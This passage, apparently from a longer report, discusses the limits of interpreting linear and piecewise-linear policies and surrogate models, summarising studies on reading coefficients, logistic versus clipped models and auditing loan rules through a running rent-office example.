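All the linear models did poorly on one of the 21 data sets, where the task is to predict whether White can win a chess endgame with a king and a rook against a lone king. Whether a square is good for the rook depends on where the kings are. According to Dawes, linear models work well when a higher value of a feature points toward the same outcome whatever the other features are, even if the relationship isn't a straight line.

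The simplest violation is called exclusive or. Suppose the rent office asks both the tenant and the landlord whether the arrears have been paid, with $x_1 = 1$ if the tenant says yes and $x_2 = 1$ if the landlord does. The office wants a caseworker to investigate when exactly one of them says yes. If it refers cases whose score $b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is above a threshold $t$, the two kinds of disagreement require

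$$b + w_1 > t \quad\text{and}\quad b + w_2 > t$$

and the two kinds of agreement require

$$b \le t \quad\text{and}\quad b + w_1 + w_2 \le t$$

Adding the first pair gives $2b + w_1 + w_2 > 2t$, and adding the second gives $2b + w_1 + w_2 \le 2t$. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. This is why each of the four linear rules in the example from Marx and colleagues got one combination wrong. A weighted sum can show whether both people said yes (equal weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5) or whether at least one did (the same weights and a threshold of 0.5), but it can't show whether exactly one did.

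The office can repair the rule by adding the product of the two features, which statisticians call an interaction:

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

This equals 1 when the two disagree and 0 when they agree. But the effect of the tenant's answer now depends on the landlord's. Changing the tenant's answer from no to yes raises the score by 1 if the landlord says no and lowers it by 1 if the landlord says yes, so a reader who looks only at the coefficient of 1 will be wrong when the landlord says yes. The problem grows with the number of features, since 20 features have 190 possible pairs.

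The office could instead have the clerk record one feature, "the two reports disagree", and give it a weight of 1. This rule is as easy to read as any other, but it works only if someone already knows that disagreement matters. Dawes expects people to supply that kind of knowledge.

### From one linear rule to several

For a while, linear policies seemed to give up very little, even in robot control. In 2018, Mania and colleagues trained policies in which each joint's force was a fixed weighted sum of the sensor readings. On the standard walking tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, these policies needed about as much simulated experience as the best methods of the time, and training them took at most a fifteenth as much computation as the fastest competing method. The researchers also found that performance varied a lot across hundreds of random starting points for training, which casts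 doubt on comparisons based on a few runs.

The result may be partly due to the tasks. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that the benchmarks reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning a sensible way to walk.

More recent work often uses piecewise linear policies, which combine several linear rules with a selector that picks one for each situation. Wabartha and Pineau (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies*, argue that a single linear policy can't solve hard tasks. Their system, the HyperCombinator, lets the designer keep the number of linear rules small, and they report a trade-off between interpretability and performance.

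Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025), in *SMOSE*, train eight linear rules together with a selector that is also linear. The selector computes a score for each rule and applies the one with the highest score, just as the rent office can choose the highest-scoring action. The table compares their average rewards with those of a neural network that has about 70,000 parameters or more and learned from the same reinforcement-learning algorithm:

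| Simulated task | Eight linear rules | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,224 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 5,255 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 11,810 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 69 |
| Reacher (closer to zero is better) | −5.5 | −3.8 |

The linear rules roughly match the network on two tasks but get only 62 percent of its reward on Ant and HalfCheetah. So the claim that linear policies match neural ones on these benchmarks no longer holds in general, even with eight rules instead of one. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity, because the results also depend on the training method. On Swimmer, small programs evolved by other researchers scored about 280, far above both the linear rules and the network.

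A piecewise-linear policy can also be hard to read. The policy for Reacher, a task in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, has 11 features, eight rules with two outputs each, and eight selector scores, which makes 264 weights, not counting constants. Vincze and colleagues interpret every rule in words. They describe some as moving the arm away from the target, and suggest that one of these builds momentum for the next steps. The weights don't establish that, because they determine only the force at each moment, and where the arm ends up also depends on its physics and on which rules apply next.

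The printed policy also contains a contradiction. In the chart of weights, the second rule's output for the second joint has coefficients of −3.0 and 3.4 on the horizontal and vertical distance to the target. The formula in the text has 3.0 and −3.4, and the interpretation relies on these signs. A reader can catch the discrepancy because the weights are printed, but needs the software to tell which version is right.

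### When the selector is opaque

In a piecewise-linear policy, a coefficient describes the effect of a feature only while the same rule applies. Suppose the rent office has two formulas for grants:

- rule A: $100 + 200x_1$
- rule B: $500 - 50x_1$

The policy uses rule A for tenants up to two months behind and rule B for the rest. A tenant who is two months behind gets 500 dollars, and one who is three months behind gets 350. The third month reduces the payment by 150 dollars, although neither rule has a coefficient of −150. A reader who knows the cut-off can work out this reduction from the two rules.

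Now suppose a neural network chooses between the rules. The reader can still compute both amounts but can't tell which one a tenant will get, or whether another month of arrears would cause a switch. The network might also use a feature that appears in neither formula. If it tended to choose rule A for men and rule B for women, sex would affect payments without having a coefficient in either published rule. If the office recorded which rule it applied in each case, an auditor could check past payments, but couldn't tell from those records what the network would have done with a different file.

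Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, avoid this problem by making the selector readable. Their program schedules jobs in a factory by switching among standard rules of thumb. One learned policy starts with the job that has the most work remaining if

$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

where $AM$ is the share of machines that are available and the other letters stand for similar summaries of the factory's state. If this fails, a second weighted sum decides between two other rules. When all five inputs are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the program uses the first rule. If $AM$ rises to 0.8, the sum falls to −0.017 and the second test selects the job with the fewest operations left. Anyone with the two formulas can trace the switch.

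Even when the selector is readable, a coefficient can mean different things in different regions. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) divides a toy navigation task into 12 regions, each with its own linear rule. In the formula for vertical movement, the coefficient on vertical position is 0.231 in one region and −1.370 in a neighboring region, so no single number or sign summarizes how the policy responds to vertical position.

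### Fitting a linear model to another policy

The AI Economist's pandemic policies were linear from the start. When a policy is a neural network or another complex system, researchers sometimes fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to its decisions and read that instead. The surrogate's fidelity is how often, and on which cases, it agrees with the original.

Psychologists fitted linear models to human judgments long before neural networks became common. Dawes traces the idea to Henry Wallace, later the US vice president, who in 1923 proposed using linear models to analyze how judges rated corn. In a 1971 study, graduate students predicted other students' grades from ten measures, and researchers fitted a linear model to each judge's predictions. Every model predicted the actual grades better than the judge it imitated. Dawes and others argued that this happens because the model keeps the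 judge's usual policy and drops the inconsistencies. The judges themselves may not have been computing weighted averages.

Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER, a method for interpreting trained agents, in 2025. According to *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), it computes the Shapley values of the features in each situation the agent met, groups the resulting lists of values into one cluster per action, and finds points midway between the clusters. It then converts these points back into situations and fits a linear regression to them. The original version handles simple tasks with two actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right.

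Qian and Zhao extend it to more actions by querying the agent for its choice at each midpoint. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, nine actions make 36 pairs, each with one midpoint. They use these 36 points to fit models with 16 features. That is about two points per feature, far below the 15 to 20 that Dawes recommends for noisy human outcomes. An agent's choices may contain no noise, but if a linear model can't fit all of them, 36 other points could produce quite different weights.

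*ReShap*, by the same two researchers and a colleague, instead fits surrogates to all the situations an agent met over many games. The table gives each surrogate's reward as a percentage of the original agent's. PPO, DQN and A2C are common training algorithms.

| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
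| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

The logistic surrogates, which compute a linear score for each action and apply softmax, often do well. Linear regression fails because it predicts the arbitrary number that the software assigns to an action. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the left and right engines seem equally suitable, the regression averages 1 and 3 and fires the main engine. This failure is evidence against coding the actions this way, not against linear scores in general.

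To understand a formula, a reader also has to understand its features. In Lunar Lander the features are physical quantities such as speed and angle, but in the other two games they are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. The linear surrogate for one Ms. Pac-Man agent has a coefficient of 0.272 on the thirteenth number, and nobody can say what that feature measures.

### When a surrogate is evidence about the original

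*ReShap* measures fidelity as the share of situations $S$ in which the surrogate $g$ and the original $f$ choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}[\,g(x) = f(x)\,]$$

A surrogate can perform well without being faithful. For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the decision tree agreed with the original in 78 percent of situations and the logistic regression in only 73 percent, yet the logistic regression earned almost twice the agent's reward. The models of the human judges likewise outperformed the judges they imitated. Someone choosing a policy might prefer the logistic regression, but it would be a poor guide to why the original agent performed badly.

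High fidelity can also be uninformative. The A2C agents in Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner each chose the same action every time, so any surrogate that always chose that action would have 100 percent agreement with the agent.

An auditor might use a surrogate's coefficient to predict what the original model would do if one feature changed from its value in case $x$ to its value in case $x'$. The change has the same effect on both models' decisions if the models agree on both cases, but agreement on $x$ alone doesn't show what the original would decide for $x'$. Overall fidelity doesn't directly measure how often the models agree on both cases. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 90 percent of cases might agree on both cases in only 81 percent of such pairs, or even fewer if many of the changed cases are unlike anything in the data.

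The cases where a surrogate disagrees with the original system may also be the ones that matter most. Suppose a complex system handles the rent office's payments and wrongly refuses disabled tenants with a missing document, who make up 3 percent of applicants. A linear surrogate that ignores disability could match 97 percent of the system's decisions. An auditor who read its coefficients would find a zero for disability, and every tenant treated unlawfully would be among the 3 percent of cases the surrogate gets wrong. A report on a surrogate should therefore give its fidelity separately for each group and describe the cases it gets wrong.

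Some methods make such zeros more likely by design. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) divides situations into regions and fits a linear surrogate in each. To keep the rules short, it drops a feature from a region if the feature's coefficient is tiny or if removing it barely increases the average error. This is reasonable for a summary, but a feature that strongly affects a few decisions can have little effect on the average error, so its absence from the surrogate is weak evidence that the original policy ignores it.

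In tasks with many steps, small disagreements build up. A surrogate that independently matches each decision 99 percent of the time has only a 13 percent chance of matching 200 in a row. After one different action, it may reach situations that the original never met, where nobody has measured its fidelity. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduce this problem by randomly varying the situations they sample, querying the original policy there, and repeatedly collecting more data and refitting. They report that on nine control tasks, their surrogates were smaller than those from earlier methods and imitated the originals more accurately.

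Even when two linear formulas behave very similarly, their coefficients can differ. *ReShap* found that its surrogates and SILVER's performed comparably at balancing the pole. For PPO agents, SILVER's formula weights the pole's angle and angular velocity equally, while ReShap's gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight as the angular velocity. The two formulas may come from separately trained agents, which could explain part of the difference. But when features move together, as angle and angular velocity may during play, different weights can produce nearly the same actions, as they did with the tenant's and landlord's reports of arrears.

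An auditor with query access can recover a system's weights exactly if the system is linear, but for other systems the estimated weights only summarize its behavior. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett et al., 2025) uses a language model's choices to estimate how much weight it gives each attribute, then compares the estimates with the model's own account of those weights.

Suppose a linear rule fitted to a language model's choices between pairs of apartments puts a weight of 0.8 on rent and 0.2 on natural light, but the model's written answer gives the two equal weight. If the rule predicts nearly all of the choices, the written answer describes them badly. If the rule predicts only 60 percent of them, where guessing would get 50, the estimated weights describe the choices badly too, and a written answer that matched those weights would be little evidence that the model had described its choices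 correctly.

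## Whether people can read and use coefficients

The second premise is that a competent reader can work out from a published rule what the policy does. A caseworker at the rent office might use the grant formula to predict a tenant's grant, to notice when it gives an absurd amount, or to decide whether to overrule it. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another. In experiments, seeing a few coefficients helped people predict a model's output but sometimes made them worse at correcting its mistakes.

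### Apartment prices with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 laypeople, who estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Some participants had a model that used two of these features and others had one that used all eight. In each group, about half saw the coefficients and half saw only the prediction. The two-feature model was

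$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The eight-feature model kept these numbers and added six more coefficients. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models almost always gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behavior came from the presentation.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new apartments, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. Ten of the twelve were ordinary. The last was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model predicted a price of about $1.5 million for it, because it adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people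 and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, estimated from the reported test statistics and group sizes. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Outcome | Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Two visible coefficients vs. the other three displays | 0.9 lower | 1.0 lower |
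| Gap between own estimate and the model's, ordinary apartments | Two visible coefficients vs. eight hidden ones | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Same gap, three-bathroom apartment | Visible vs. hidden coefficients | 0.2 smaller | 0.3 smaller |

People who saw two coefficients were much better at predicting the model's output. They didn't follow the model any more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have helped them. Participants with a model made much smaller errors than those without one, but on average they still did worse than the model alone.

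The model priced the three-bathroom apartment far too high, so staying close to its price was a mistake. Participants who saw coefficients stayed closer to it, by about $37,000 in the first experiment. The difference is modest next to $1.5 million, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if transparency helped people catch errors. The results are less clear for a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that sold for $649,000 and that the two-feature model priced at $1.19 million. Participants who saw coefficients made larger errors about its sale price, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's.

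The number of coefficients also mattered. In a later, unplanned analysis of both experiments, the researchers found that people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst of the four groups at predicting the model's output and made the least accurate price estimates of their own.

### Testing the overload explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers on the screen overloaded people, who then overlooked the odd layout. They also consider anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just thought about. Participants who saw two coefficients could work out the model's inflated price, so they had a high number in mind when they gave their own estimate. Those who saw no coefficients seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower guess.

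In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model, and could revise their estimates afterward. Seeing the coefficients no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. The experiment also measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's prediction, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of 0.4. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients and people who used the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden.

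The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested overload more directly. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Half the participants saw a message saying that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices, by about 0.4 standard deviations. With the message, the difference disappeared for the three-bathroom apartment from the earlier experiments. For a more extreme apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference of about 0.16 standard deviations was not statistically significant.

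These results fit the overload explanation but don't establish it. The message also asked people to take the layout into account, so it could have helped those who had noticed the bathrooms but trusted a formula they could see. An agency could still use the findings without settling this, by flagging unusual files and asking caseworkers for their own estimate before showing them the formula's.

People can correct a flawed model in some settings. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), 42 participants received explanations of a model trained on undersampled data, and their average error was 99, compared with the model's 121. Receiving the explanations through a chat rather than fixed questions and answers made no significant difference. Since both groups had explanations, the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

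### Alice, Bob and a coefficient of 1.61

The coefficients in the apartment model are in dollars, the same unit as its output. Many policies produce a probability, and their coefficients are in log-odds. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with two people, Alice and Bob. A logistic model puts Alice's risk at 0.10 and Bob's at 0.25, and anyone at 0.5 or above counts as high-risk. Both learn that a feature has a coefficient of 1.61 and want to know what would happen if the feature rose by one unit.

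Since $e^{1.61}$ is about 5, the increase multiplies each person's odds by 5:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Odds before | 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11 | 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33 |
| Odds after | 0.56 | 1.67 |
| Risk after | 0.56 / 1.56 = 0.36 | 1.67 / 2.67 = 0.63 |

Alice's risk rises by 26 percentage points and she stays low-risk, while Bob's rises by about 38 points and he becomes high-risk. Neither could have seen this from the coefficient of 1.61 without converting it to a change in risk.

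Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the logistic curve with a clipped straight line. If $z$ is the linear score, the new risk is

$$\hat{y} = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\alpha}\right)\right), \qquad \alpha \approx 2.6$$

They call the result a linearised additive model. They chose $\alpha$ to minimize the squared difference between the line and the curve, summed over all scores, and proved that no other function made of three straight pieces does better. The same $\alpha$ works for every logistic model, without retraining. Dividing each coefficient by 5.2 (twice $\alpha$) turns the 1.61 into 0.31, so a one-unit increase adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk, unless the risk reaches 0% or 100%.

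Their illustration adds 0.31 to the original risks, giving 0.41 for Alice and 0.56 for Bob. These figures are slightly off because the new formula also changes the starting risks. Alice would go from 0.08 to 0.39 and Bob from 0.29 to 0.60. The classifications are the same either way. Both the curve and the line equal 0.5 when the score is zero, so a cut-off of 0.5 gives everyone the same decision under either version.

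### What the clipped version costs

Replacing the curve with a clipped line lowered the AUC by at most about 0.003 on public data about consumer credit and company bankruptcy. A small loss is expected, because the clipped line keeps cases in the same order except for ties at 0 and 1. Calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies, worsened somewhat more. The average calibration error rose by about 0.005 and the maximum by about 0.03.

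The ties are a bigger problem for readers. The clipped version rounds risks below about 7 percent to 0 and risks above about 93 percent to 1. On loans from Lending Club, two of the clipped models gave roughly 80 percent of cases a risk of exactly 0 or 1, so the easily readable coefficients would take effect only for the remaining fifth.

An agency that wants the benefit also has to make its decisions with the clipped version. If it kept making decisions with the logistic formula and published the clipped coefficients as an explanation, it would be publishing a surrogate, and it would tell Bob to expect an increase of 31 points when the real increase was 38.

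### A test with 36 practitioners

Dervovic and colleagues tested both versions on AI researchers and practitioners at their firm, JPMorgan. They invited 101 people, received 46 responses and analyzed the 36 that were complete enough. In each of six scenarios, participants saw the coefficients of a logistic model and its clipped version, each with two features and an intercept. They also saw both models' outputs for one case. They then had to say whether a change in one feature would raise or lower each output and by roughly how much, choosing among 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and "don't know".

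Participants correctly identified the size of a change more often with the clipped version than with the logistic version, by 23 to 50 percentage points (a 95 percent confidence interval). The advantage for direction was only 3 to 16 points, since the sign of a coefficient gives the direction in both versions. When asked about the size of a change in the logistic version, participants most often answered "don't know", followed by wrong answers. They didn't fully notice the difference in their own performance. Thirteen found the clipped version easier and one preferred the logistic version, but the most common answer was that neither was easier.

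The sample was small, everyone worked at one firm, and real policies usually have more than two features. Participants also weren't told what kind of formula they were looking at. Multiplying the coefficient by the change gives the right answer for the clipped version inside its limits, but for the logistic version participants had to guess the curve from three practice scenarios. The study is therefore good evidence that skilled people can't use coefficients well without knowing the output function, but weaker evidence that they would fail if they knew the model was logistic and had a calculator.

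The practice scenarios were worked what-if cases that showed participants how the outputs changed as one feature moved further and further from its starting value. They evidently weren't enough to teach people the logistic curve. Because every participant saw them, the study can't show whether they helped.

### Weights, contributions and mental shortcuts

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared linear weights with decision trees as explanations of a neural network. The 340 online participants worked with wines or mushrooms described by six features. Some saw a weight for each feature, others a tree of if-then rules, and a third group a mixture of the two. In 40 trials, participants predicted which of two labels the network would give, and in another 40 they tried to change the label by altering one feature. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and did not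 take part, so the results probably overstate how well the general public would do.

Whether people did better with the tree or the weights depended on the data. On mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, people who could see the tree predicted the label correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for people with weights. On wine, participants working from memory did better with weights (72 versus 64 percent). Guessing would give 50 percent. The weights agreed with the network on 90 percent of the chosen cases, so someone who applied them without error would have scored 90 percent.

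Changing the label was harder. On the wine data, people succeeded in 44 percent of trials with weights and 27 percent with the tree. Part of the difficulty was that the explanations did not match the network perfectly, so a change that crossed the linear model's boundary did not always cross the network's. People would probably do better if the policy itself were linear.

In a preliminary study, the researchers asked 24 students to think aloud. Some multiplied weights by values, but rounded heavily and skipped features that contributed little. Others remembered only the signs of the weights and judged from bars on the screen whether each value looked high or low. These shortcuts work when the total is far from the threshold, but one student found it hard to decide when the total was close to zero. Applicants have the most reason to check an agency's arithmetic in such close cases.

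The proper way to change a label is to divide the required change in the score by a feature's weight, which gives the change needed in that feature. If the score has to fall by 290 and the weight on height is 90, height must fall by a little over 3. One student did this. Others repeated a change from an earlier trial, which might not work for the new case.

An agency could do the multiplication for people and display each feature's contribution. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 students thought aloud while using two such displays. One used bars to show only how important each feature was, and the other also showed which label the feature favored. All the students who saw the direction estimated the sum of the bars, which is the correct method. With importance alone, students used several strategies, and some looked for patterns in the bars while ignoring the features' values.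 This is a reason to show signed contributions, though a think-aloud study of 20 students can't establish how much they improve accuracy.

### Points tables at the bedside

Clinicians often use scores without a computer, so even small whole-number weights may matter to them. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), 18 clinicians from six countries compared points tables, which give items different whole-number weights, with checklists, which give every item one point. The comparison covered four tasks, such as estimating the risk of sepsis, and the researchers told the clinicians to assume that both kinds of score were equally accurate.

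The clinicians judged the checklist easier to use under time pressure in 71 percent of comparisons, and preferred to deploy it in 81 percent. Some commented that weights such as 3 and 5 would require mental arithmetic or electronic help. Still, they rated their willingness to use scores that need arithmetic at 3.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.3 for checklists. The weights don't explain the whole preference, because the two kinds of score also used different features and the clinicians liked the checklists' medical ratios. The study measured the clinicians' opinions, not how often they made mistakes at the bedside.

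If Dawes is right that equal weights often predict well, a checklist may lose little accuracy. But the clinicians' answers about trust suggest that they wanted a rule to be validated as well as readable. Their average trust in an AI-generated score was 2.7 out of 5, and it rose to 4.4 if they assumed the score had been validated on 50,000 other patients.

### When to overrule a score

Whether a professional should overrule a score depends on how the professional's errors compare with the score's. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies this using a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool that scores arrested people on age and criminal history. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release without a deposit. In the interim data, a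 judge saw the recommendation in a randomly selected half of about 1,900 cases.

When the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, the decision differed from it in 30 percent of cases. Seeing it reduced this to about 25 percent but did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. A decision counted as wrong if it imposed bail on someone who would have caused no trouble after release, or released someone who then caused trouble. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more wrong decisions than the judge made, whether trouble meant missing a court date or committing a new violent crime, mainly because the tool recommended bail for many people who didn't need it.

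The judge was right not to defer completely, because a judge may learn things at a hearing that no feature records. Participants in the apartment experiments probably knew little of use beyond what was on the screen, so they would have done better to follow the model on ordinary apartments. But judges aren't reliably better than formulas. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a 2018 study in which judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48 percent.

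The Wisconsin trial varied whether the judge saw a recommendation, not whether the judge saw the weights behind it, so it can't show whether coefficients help professionals choose when to overrule. *Triage Score* (2026) may offer better evidence on overruling. It analyzes a randomized trial of the same tool in Utah, where the researchers could observe all the information that judges had when they decided. This should help to separate informed decisions to overrule from arbitrary ones.

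### Auditors and caseworkers read differently

Most of these experiments tested people who had to judge one case after another with little time and no software. Visible coefficients are much more useful to an auditor, who can use a spreadsheet and choose which cases to examine. For example, seeing the $350,000 coefficient did not protect participants from a bad prediction, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it to find one. They designed the three-bathroom apartment by asking where that coefficient would give absurd results, and they note that this would have been harder with a black box.

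An auditor could find a flaw in the rent office's grant formula in the same way. Setting every feature to zero leaves the intercept of 100, so a tenant who owes nothing, has no eviction notice and has a complete file would get 100 dollars. A caseworker who sees only tenants in arrears might never notice this.

The second premise is therefore most plausible when a rule is short, published with its output function, and read by someone who has time to construct test cases. It is much less plausible for an applicant who receives a list of eight log-odds coefficients. None of these studies gave auditors a real agency's published weights and measured which problems they found, so the case that auditors can use coefficients rests on examples like the three-bathroom apartment.

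## Tests an auditor can run on the weights

An auditor who has an agency's weights and a spreadsheet can run several tests, and most of them take only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the rent office also offers interest-free loans, and approves every tenant who scores at least 1 on

$$s = 0.2x_1 - 0.5x_2 - 0.3x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$x_1$ is the number of full years the tenant has spent in their current job, capped at 10. $x_2$ is 1 if the tenant works part-time, $x_3$ is the number of loan payments they missed in the past year (from 0 to 4), and $x_4$ is 1 if they have a guarantor.

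### Signs and forbidden features

Before looking at the weights, the auditor writes down which direction each feature should push the score and which features the agency may not use. The loan rule passes this test because long employment and a guarantor help, missed payments hurt, and the formula has no term for sex.

A credit model in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) would fail this test. The paper fits a logistic regression to public data and lists the smallest changes that would get a 28-year-old approved. One is an increase from zero to one in the number of payments that were 60 to 89 days late, so the weight on serious lateness must have favored approval. That weight may have come from correlations among several counts of late payments, but a lender would still have trouble defending it.

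The auditor checks whether any forbidden feature has a non-zero weight. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) point out in *XAudit* that a linear yes-or-no rule responds to a feature if and only if that feature's weight is non-zero. They assume that features can take any value, but real forms restrict them. Every score under the loan rule is a multiple of 0.1, so an extra 0.05 for men would raise a score of 0.9 only to 0.95 and never change a decision. With an extra 0.1, men who would otherwise score 0.9 would get loans, while women with the same file would be refused.

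A weight of zero is weaker evidence than a nonzero weight, because a correlated feature can carry the same information. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) describes this problem in Europe, where insurers may not use gender to set prices but a complex model can infer it from other facts about the customer. Under softmax, the auditor also has to compare weights across actions.

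### Largest influence and extreme scores

The most a feature can move a score is the absolute value of its weight times the width of its permitted range:

| Feature | Weight | Permitted values | Largest influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current job | 0.2 | 0 to 10 | 2.0 |
| Part-time work | −0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.3 | 0 to 4 | 1.2 |
| Guarantor | 0.4 | 0 or 1 | 0.4 |

Years in the job have the smallest weight but can change the score the most. The auditor finds the highest possible score by setting each feature with a positive weight to its maximum and each feature with a negative weight to its minimum, which gives 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4. The opposite choices give the lowest score, −0.5 − 1.2 = −1.7.

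An auditor can use the same calculation to find exclusions that the formula doesn't state. When $x_1 = 0$, the best possible score is 0.4, so nobody in the first year of a job can get a loan. A full-time worker with a guarantor and no missed payments needs three years in the job, and a part-time worker with an equally good file needs six. But a tenant with four missed payments gets a loan after ten years in a full-time job with a guarantor, because 2.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.2. The office may not have intended to exclude every first-year worker or to approve this tenant.

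These limits are exact only if applicants can have every combination of permitted values. If a form has separate yes/no features for having a lease, having no lease and staying with friends, no applicant can have all three set to 1, so the auditor must use only the best of the three. A feature's largest possible influence can also be far from its typical influence, which the auditor can find only with data on applicants. If nearly all applicants have been in their jobs for two to four years, this feature separates them by at most 0.4, less than the penalty for part-time work.

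### What would change a decision

A refused tenant may want to know what would lead to approval. Take someone with two years in a part-time job, one missed payment and no guarantor. The score is 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.4, which is 1.4 below the threshold. Dividing this gap by each weight gives the change that would be enough by itself:

- years in the job: 1.4 / 0.2 = 7 more years
- part-time work: 1.4 / 0.5 = 2.8, but the feature can fall only by 1
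- missed payments: 1.4 / 0.3 = 4.7, but there is only one to remove
- guarantor: 1.4 / 0.4 = 3.5, but the feature can rise only by 1

The last three changes together add 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2, which still isn't enough, so the tenant cannot get a loan until another year has passed. Ustun and colleagues use the term "recourse" for a person's ability to change a decision by altering features that they can change.

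Simple addition is enough in this example, but permitted changes often depend on each other. Suppose the tenant can get full-time hours only by changing employers, which resets the years in the job to zero. With a guarantor and no missed payments, the score is then 0.4, and the tenant needs three years in the new job. Staying in the part-time job would take four more years.

Ustun and colleagues handle such cases with an integer program, which is an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For each feature $j$ that the person can change, the auditor lists the permitted changes $a_{j1}, a_{j2}, \ldots$ and gives each a cost $c_{jk}$. The variable $v_{jk}$ is 1 if the solution uses that change and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of $t$, the program is

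$$\min \sum_{j,k} c_{jk}v_{jk} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j,k} w_j a_{jk} v_{jk} \ge t - s(x), \qquad \sum_k v_{jk} \le 1 \text{ for each } j$$

The first condition requires the changes to close the gap, and the second allows at most one change per feature. The auditor can add other conditions, such as one linking hours to years in the job. A solver then finds the easiest set of changes or proves that no set works. In the researchers' experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second. The proof is an advance over ordinary searches, which may miss a set of changes that works.

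The proof depends on the list of permitted changes. If any changeable feature has a non-zero weight and no upper or lower limit, everyone formally has recourse. For example, a large enough income could offset any penalty. Ustun and colleagues therefore suggest setting loose limits and reporting how hard the changes are. One of their measures of difficulty is the largest percentile shift required in any feature. A value of 0.25 means the person has to move at least one feature by 25 percentiles, for example from the median income to the 75th percentile.

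They used this measure in three audits of logistic regressions fitted to public credit data:

- On 30,000 credit-card customers, they varied a penalty that makes the model use fewer features. This barely changed the error rate, but the models with heavier penalties left some people without recourse and nearly doubled the median cost for the rest, from 0.20 to 0.39. The people without recourse were stuck because of a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted. Replacing "ever" with "recently" could give them a way back.
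- On a second data set, they removed everyone under 35 from the training data. The median cost for young adults rose to 0.66, compared with 0.14 for a model trained on all ages, although both models approved the same share of people overall.
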